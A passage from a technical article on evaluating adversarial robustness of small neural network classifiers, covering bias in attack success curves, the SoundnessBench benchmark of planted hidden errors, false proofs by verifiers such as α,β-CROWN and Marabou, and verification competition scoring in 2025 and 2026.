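One could more directly estimate δ̂ for each input as d*, the distance to the closest adversarial example any attack has found, and plot PGD's success rate against d*. Since d* can be larger than δ̂ but not smaller, this distorts the curve.

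Some inputs drop out altogether. If δ̂ is below the budget but every attack misses the errors within it, d* is above the budget and the input looks robust. PGD's failure on that input then no longer counts as a miss. Suppose PGD succeeds on a share s of the truly vulnerable inputs at some distance, and the reference attacks together succeed on a share e, including all of PGD's successes. The measured success rate is then s/e instead of s. An invented example with 100 vulnerable inputs in each group shows the effect:

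| Inputs | PGD finds | Reference attacks find | True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ̂ well below the budget | 95 | 99 | 95% | 96% |
| δ̂ close to the budget | 50 | 70 | 50% | 71% |

The true success rate falls by 45 points, but the measured rate falls by only 25. The error is largest near the budget because the reference attacks miss most there. If PGD is the only reference attack, its measured success rate is 100% at every distance.

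The reference attacks can also place inputs at the wrong distance. Suppose 50 inputs all have δ̂ at half the budget. PGD succeeds on 40 of them, and the reference attacks find the nearest error for those 40. For the other 10, the reference attacks find an error only at 80% of the budget. The true success rate at half the budget is 80%, but the estimated curve shows 100% there and 0% at 80% of the budget. Success therefore appears to fall steeply with distance, even though all the inputs have the same δ̂.

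Dropped inputs make the curve too flat, while misplaced ones can make it too steep, and these errors generally won't cancel out. On UG100's small MNIST networks, the best of seven attacks had an average gap of 4%. Even a gap that small would remove every input with δ̂ above 96% of the budget, where the curve may fall most steeply. No one knows the size of the gap for large networks.

Incomplete verifiers can limit this uncertainty. If one proves there is no error within a distance d₀, then δ̂ must lie between d₀ and d*. When d₀ and d* are close, the input can go on the curve with little risk of being misplaced. But leaving out the other inputs would bias the curve again, because the inputs that are hardest to attack may also have the widest intervals. A researcher could instead keep every input whose d₀ is below the budget and calculate the lowest and highest success rates that the intervals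 allow.

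## Networks trained to hide their adversarial examples

Tjeng and colleagues suggested that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it to have its adversarial examples just inside the perturbation budget. They didn't train such a network. If the smallest adversarial perturbation, δ̂, were at least 98% of the budget for every input, the network really would be robust at 97% of the budget. Placing adversarial examples near the edge of the budget may not be enough to fool PGD. On a linear classifier, PGD with enough steps succeeds from every starting point even when δ̂ is 99% of the budget. Training would also have to shape the loss so that attacks move away from the adversarial examples.

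The closest test is *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which hides errors in networks to catch verifiers that make false claims. When a verifier claims to have proved an input robust and no attack can find an error, it is hard to tell whether the claim is true. In the 2023 verification competition, one tool claimed proofs for an entire vision transformer benchmark in which no participant had found an error, and the proofs later turned out to be unsound. If an error has been planted deliberately, any claimed proof that the input is robust must be false.

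### Planting an error while training against attacks

Each network in SoundnessBench learned only 20 inputs. Zhou and colleagues built them like this:

1. Draw 20 inputs with random coordinates between −1 and 1, far enough apart that their allowed balls don't overlap. Give each one of two labels at random.
2. For ten of the inputs, pick a point to turn into an error by moving every coordinate up or down by 98% to 100% of the budget. The point therefore lies close to a corner of the ball.
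3. Train the network for 5,000 passes over the data on the sum of two losses.

One loss creates the error. For a planted point x′ with true class y and wrong class t, it is in essence

L = max(0, f_y(x′) − f_t(x′) + 0.01)

This loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so it does not push training to widen the lead further. Cross-entropy would keep widening it, and Zhou and colleagues found that this made the planted errors easier for attacks to find.

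The other loss is adversarial training on all 20 inputs, using PGD with up to 150 starts of 150 steps each. It trains the network to answer correctly wherever the attack ends up. The two aims conflict, and training on the newest perturbation often made the network answer incorrectly on older ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept the perturbations from the last 300 passes and trained on all of them.

### How many planted errors survived

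The benchmark has 26 small networks, including convolutional and fully connected networks and vision transformers. Their inputs have 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, and the budget is 0.2 or 0.5. All 260 planted points became errors. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every input with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. On 206 of the 260 inputs (79%), neither attack found an error.

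At least seven of the ten planted errors survived on 22 of the networks. The exceptions were two networks with average pooling, a network with sigmoid units and a deep fully connected network. The result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky training run. When Zhou and colleagues retrained two of the networks, each with four new random seeds, four to ten errors survived on one and eight to ten on the other.

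A thousand failed starts show only that each start's chance of success is probably below 0.3%, and few evaluators would try that many. A standard evaluation would wrongly rate these inputs as robust.

On the ten combinations of architecture and input size tested at both budgets, 63 of 100 planted errors stayed hidden at a budget of 0.2 and 94 of 100 at 0.5. Tjeng and colleagues also found higher miss rates on networks trained for larger budgets, but here the networks with average pooling account for more than half of the difference. In a separate experiment with five training runs per setting, one convolutional architecture hid slightly more errors at the smaller budget, an average of 8.1 out of ten compared with 6.6 at the larger one.

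These networks differ greatly from real classifiers. Their inputs are random numbers, their labels have no pattern, and even the largest input has less than a tenth as many coordinates as an MNIST image. Zhou and colleagues kept the inputs and networks small because verifiers struggle with larger networks, which would therefore expose fewer of the verifiers' faults.

A more serious limit is that each network hides errors around inputs it trained on, after 5,000 passes in which to learn how PGD behaves around each one. Evaluators normally attack test inputs that the network has never seen. To look robust on those, a network would have to learn a general way of hiding errors while also removing the easy ones, and SoundnessBench doesn't test whether this is possible.

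### Near the edge of the ball or near the decision boundary?

The planted errors are near the edge of the allowed ball, as Tjeng and colleagues suggested. They are also very close to the decision boundary, so a tiny further change makes the network correct again. Zhou and colleagues used PGD to look for the correctly classified point nearest to each planted error in two networks. The average distance was 0.00026 in the network with a budget of 0.5 and 0.00073 in the one with a budget of 0.2. PGD may have missed closer points, so the true distances could be smaller.

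Errors near the edge of the ball must also be fairly near the decision boundary. Every error in the ball is between δ̂ and ε from the original input. Moving an error straight back towards the original by slightly more than ε − δ̂ brings it within δ̂, where the network is always correct, so no error in the ball can be further than ε − δ̂ from the decision boundary. With δ̂ at 98% of ε, this limit is 0.01 for the first network and 0.004 for the second. The measured distances are about 38 and 5 times smaller, so being near the edge doesn't explain them on its own.

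The reverse doesn't hold, since a tiny pocket of errors can lie anywhere in the ball. A one-coordinate example separates the two effects. Let s range from −0.5 to 0.5, with an error planted at s = c, and let the margin be the smaller of

0.4 − 0.2 · |s − c| and k · |s − c| − 0.01

Around c, the margin dips just below zero. Outside the dip, it falls slowly in the direction away from c, so an attack that starts there moves away from the error. A larger k makes the dip narrower without making it deeper. If the attack's steps are small enough not to jump over the error, the share of random starts that succeed is:

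| | Error at half the budget (c = 0.25) | Error at 99% of the budget (c = 0.495) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide dip (k = 4), error 0.0025 from the boundary | 20% | 10% |
| Narrow dip (k = 40), error 0.00025 from the boundary | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Moving the error to the edge cuts off part of the dip and at most halves the success rate. Making the dip ten times narrower reduces the rate by a factor of about seven to ten. But small factors multiply when many coordinates all have to start in the right range. Halving the chance in each of 25 coordinates would divide the overall chance by more than 30 million, so placing an error near a corner could make it much harder to find.

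The corner could also make the error easier to find, because PGD's projection often leaves coordinates at their limits. A ball with ten coordinates has only 1,024 corners, few enough to check one by one, but checking them would find the planted error only if the pocket reached the corner. On the network with a budget of 0.5, the planted points can be up to 0.01 from the corner, much farther than their average distance to the decision boundary.

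Zhou and colleagues' own experiments support the boundary explanation, but only indirectly. They trained one convolutional architecture with and without the cap on the wrong class's lead, at two budgets and two input sizes, with five runs each. The average number of hidden errors out of ten was:

| Budget and input size | Cross-entropy, no cap | Lead capped at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 25 coordinates | 1.2 | 6.2 |
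| 0.2, 75 coordinates | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5, 25 coordinates | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.5, 75 coordinates | 0 | 5.8 |

The planted points were equally close to the edge in both columns, so being near the edge wasn't enough to hide them. A larger lead probably creates a wider pocket that more attack runs reach. But Zhou and colleagues didn't measure distances to the boundary for the networks without the cap, and they never moved the planted points away from the edge. Planting errors at half the budget with the same capped lead would show whether being near the edge helps hide them.

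### The false proofs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the hidden errors, some of them in two versions, with 100 seconds per case. Three made false claims:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT claimed proofs on two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. On one network, α,β-CROWN claimed to have proved all nine vulnerable inputs robust. Both tools relied on the same software library, which wrongly assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the fault.
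- The 2023 version of Marabou claimed proofs for 29 of 30 vulnerable inputs on three networks, one with tanh units and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but they haven't found the cause.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, although neither could run on the vision transformers. Usually the verifiers neither claimed a proof nor found the hidden adversarial example. No verifier found any hidden adversarial examples for the vision transformers or two groups of convolutional networks.

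False proofs of robustness can make an attack look better than it is. Researchers use a complete verifier to determine which of the attack's failures count as misses, so if the verifier wrongly certifies a vulnerable input as robust, the attack's failure on that input isn't counted.

SoundnessBench can miss a fault in a verifier, because it exposes one only when the faulty verifier completes a proof. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke two verifiers by making them shrink both the ball and their bounds on the network's units. Shrinking the ball by more than 2% can leave the planted error outside it, but the first false proof appeared only at reductions of 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. With smaller reductions, the verifiers probably still couldn't complete a proof.

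### Results in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. Every case in it contained an error, which was stated in the description. Zhou and colleagues had included inputs without planted errors so that developers couldn't assume this. A developer who knows that every case has an error can avoid false claims by never reporting a proof.

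The competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for a wrong one. A proof counted as wrong only if another tool produced a valid adversarial example. The organizers scored the results twice, once requiring examples to violate the specification exactly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 points, the maximum for 16 benchmarks worth up to 100 each, so it had the top score on SoundnessBench too.

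The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results across all benchmarks from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich. Calculations from the published totals and scores suggest that these 12 and 18 extra mistakes were false proofs on SoundnessBench, and that α,β-CROWN found errors in 50 cases and NeuralSAT in 30.

If so, exact scoring had accepted 30 false proofs. The adversarial examples that contradicted them were apparently so close to the decision boundary that whether they counted depended on rounding. The large number of errors found also suggests that the competition cases were easier than those in the original benchmark, or that the tools had improved.

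Ladner and colleagues list a new version for 2026, with 60 cases on two networks and an average time limit of 150 seconds. Its description no longer includes a guarantee that every case has an error. Among the 13 tools in the overall competition, α,β-CROWN finished first, NeuralSAT fourth and CORA sixth, but these rankings combine many benchmarks and are little evidence of how well the tools find planted errors.

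Under the 2026 rules, an adversarial example that meets the output condition only within the tolerance earns full points, but the organizers can't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. A false proof may therefore go unpenalized if the only adversarial examples found are this close to the boundary. Checking claims against the planted points would help catch false proofs whenever those points meet the condition without the tolerance. After the 2025 competition, the organizers said they would explore using known answers to check claims.

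### Planted errors as a test of attacks

An evaluator can also plant adversarial examples to test whether an attack is strong enough to find them. Zhou and colleagues credit this use to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to identify weak attacks and therefore weak evaluations of defences. Its planted examples didn't need to stay hidden from strong attacks.

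Suppose an evaluator plants an adversarial example near each of 100 inputs and the attack finds 60 of them. The attack has missed 40% of the adversarial examples known to exist, so its failures on the rest of the test set are poor evidence of robustness. This method does not need a complete verifier, which makes it attractive for large networks.

A good result is harder to interpret, because an attack that finds all 100 planted errors may still miss natural ones that are harder to reach. Planting an error also changes at least part of the network, so the loss landscape in the test may differ from the one the evaluator cares about.

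SoundnessBench would be a poor test of this kind. Zhou and colleagues removed every input on which PGD or AutoAttack succeeded, so both attacks score close to zero by design. A ten-step version of PGD would probably score zero as well, so the test couldn't distinguish the two versions. Other attacks would have an unfair advantage because the inputs they can break were not removed. A useful test needs planted errors of varying difficulty, chosen without looking at which attacks succeed.

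### Can ordinary training hide errors by accident?

Training can unintentionally hide a network's errors from a weak attack. The best-known case is catastrophic overfitting, which can happen when a network trains on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. The network suddenly becomes very accurate against that attack but loses most of its robustness to attacks with many steps.

A one-coordinate example shows how. Take a budget of 0.3 and the margin

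m(s) = 0.2 − 6s + 20s²

At the original input, s = 0, the margin is 0.2 and falls as s increases. A single step of 0.3 goes straight to the edge of the ball, where the margin is 0.2 again, so the attack fails. But the classifier is wrong everywhere between about 0.04 and 0.26, and PGD with small steps finds an error almost immediately. The nearest error is at 13% of the budget, so a one-step attack can miss an error well inside the ball.

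It is less clear whether multi-step adversarial training hides errors from PGD itself. Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging gradients improved attacks more on networks trained with one-step attacks than on networks trained with PGD. This suggests that one-step training leaves more errors that PGD misses, and that training with PGD reduces the problem without eliminating it.

SoundnessBench offers some evidence that hiding errors from strong attacks takes effort. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on the newest perturbation, as ordinary adversarial training does, none of the planted errors stayed hidden in any of the four settings, with five runs each. Keeping the last ten perturbations didn't help either, and errors stayed hidden only when they kept 100 or more.

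This doesn't rule out accidental hiding, because an accidental error, unlike a planted one, doesn't have to be at a particular point. Each network had ten inputs without a planted error, which could have revealed such cases, but PGD and AutoAttack found no errors on any of these 260 inputs. On four networks with one convolutional layer, however, even the most successful verifier configuration proved fewer than half of these inputs robust, and the unproven ones may have errors that nobody planted.
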